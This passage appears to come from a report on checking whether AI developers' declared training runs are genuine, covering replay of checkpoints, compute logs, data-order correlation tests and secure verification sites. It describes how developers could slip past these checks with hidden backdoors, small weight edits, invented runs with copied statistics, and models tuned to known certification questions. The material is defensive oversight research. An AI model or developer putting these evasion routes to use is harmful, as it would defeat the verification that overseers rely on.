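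A modest addition to a few segments can escape all these tests. For this reason, Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights, and they leave open whether a developer could mask larger changes by misreporting its settings. The targeted attack in *OVIG* makes a change too small for memorization tests to detect. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the researchers' simplified version of such a test, the same rate as with no check.

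### Cost and false alarms

Choi and colleagues estimate that their tests cost 1.3 per cent as much as the original training. For every passage in a 1 per cent sample, the verifier makes four error calculations, two on the passage itself and two on comparison passages. Each takes about a third as much computing as training on a passage, so the total is

0.01 × 4 × ⅓ = 1.3%.

For the invented run, this would cost about $2.2 million, not including the cost of replaying suspicious segments. The verifier also needs the weights from every checkpoint it tests.

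Honest runs can look suspicious too. Memorization becomes weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and was hard to see at the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model. A planned change in the data or the learning rate could also cause a jump in the error or the weights. The verifier should check the committed schedule and event log for such changes, then replay the segment if none of them explains the jump.

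Tests must use the committed weights, because a developer can copy convincing statistics from an honest run. *SciCheck* tested three programs that looked for anomalies in the gradient statistics reported by the developer. Given one invented run and one honest run, the programs rated the invented one as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying parts of the run was the only check that caught the invented runs.

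### Comparing the run with the compute log

Replay also helps with compute accounting, because it shows how much computing the declared work needs. A 100-step segment of the invented run should take 50,000 chips ten minutes, or 8,333 chip-hours. If the log shows twelve minutes, 1,667 chip-hours are unexplained.

A crash or a slow save could explain a two-minute gap in one segment. If every segment has the same gap, the developer may have added undeclared batches or trained another model at the same time. But a small cluster often spends less time on communication than a large one, so a replay on a few hundred chips may need fewer chip-hours than the original training. The verifier should allow for this difference, ideally by using speed measurements that the developer committed to while the original cluster was running.

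If the log shows only 5,000 chip-hours for the segment, the declared chips probably could not have done the declared work. The developer may have used chips it did not declare, or invented the segment. An innocent explanation is a fault in the log, such as missing entries for one building, which the developer could support with electricity readings from that building.

Because the developer could have invented both the run and the log, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call for an independent witness, such as network taps.

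### If the checkpoints are lost

If the developer has lost its checkpoints but still has the data and their order, the verifier can test the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a developer to prove that somebody else is using its model. The method relies on the same gradual forgetting. A finished model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training than to text from early on.

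A verifier can check a committed data order by ranking a random sample of training passages twice, once by their position in that order and once by the probability that the model assigns to them. The verifier then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing the probabilities with those from an unrelated model makes the test more sensitive, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.

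With n passages, the strength of the evidence depends on

t = ρ √( (n − 2) / (1 − ρ²) )

If the correlation is only 0.02 across 100,000 passages, t is about 6.3, and the chance of a correlation at least this strong between unrelated rankings is about one in 8 billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models made by further training Pythia and another open family, OLMo. The original models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The method therefore often works even on modified models, but a weak correlation does not prove that the record is false.

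The calculation assumes the developer shuffled its data at random. If the developer could choose the order after training, it could sort the passages to fit the model. The verifier should therefore rely on the test only if the developer committed to the order before training, preferably using a seed derived from the dataset. If training had several stages with different data, the verifier should test each stage separately.

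A strong correlation links the model to the committed order, but does not rule out undeclared batches between the declared ones.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Inclusion proofs let the developer keep most of its data and log entries secret, but they protect the weights much less, because replaying even one training step requires the full training state.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier receive only hashes at first, and that the developer supply the data and weights only on a secure cluster during the check. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that all sides trust not to leak secrets, but call it "a tall order." The developer would inspect the verifier's software and bring in the files, and the computers would have no outside connection. To test the equipment, the verifier could change a batch after the hash check and confirm that the replay fails.

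The two sides also have to agree on what information may leave the site. Pass-or-fail results for 300 segments fit in 38 bytes, far too little to smuggle out a model, but a list of the error in every weight could reveal a great deal. The site would have to be large, because the 300 replays would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 2,560 chips at the original efficiency.

Scher and Thiergart also consider trusted execution environments, which could run a program that both sides have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other. But they too warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to show that sampled steps match the committed roots. Their design has not been built, and they expect a working proof of concept to take about three years.

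A verifier may also want to test the committed model's abilities, which requires new questions. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer that knows the test questions can prepare a model that answers more than 99 per cent of them correctly, but less than 30 per cent of new questions of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks. An old commitment helps here, because a developer that committed to its model in 2026 could not have prepared it for questions the verifier wrote in 2036.
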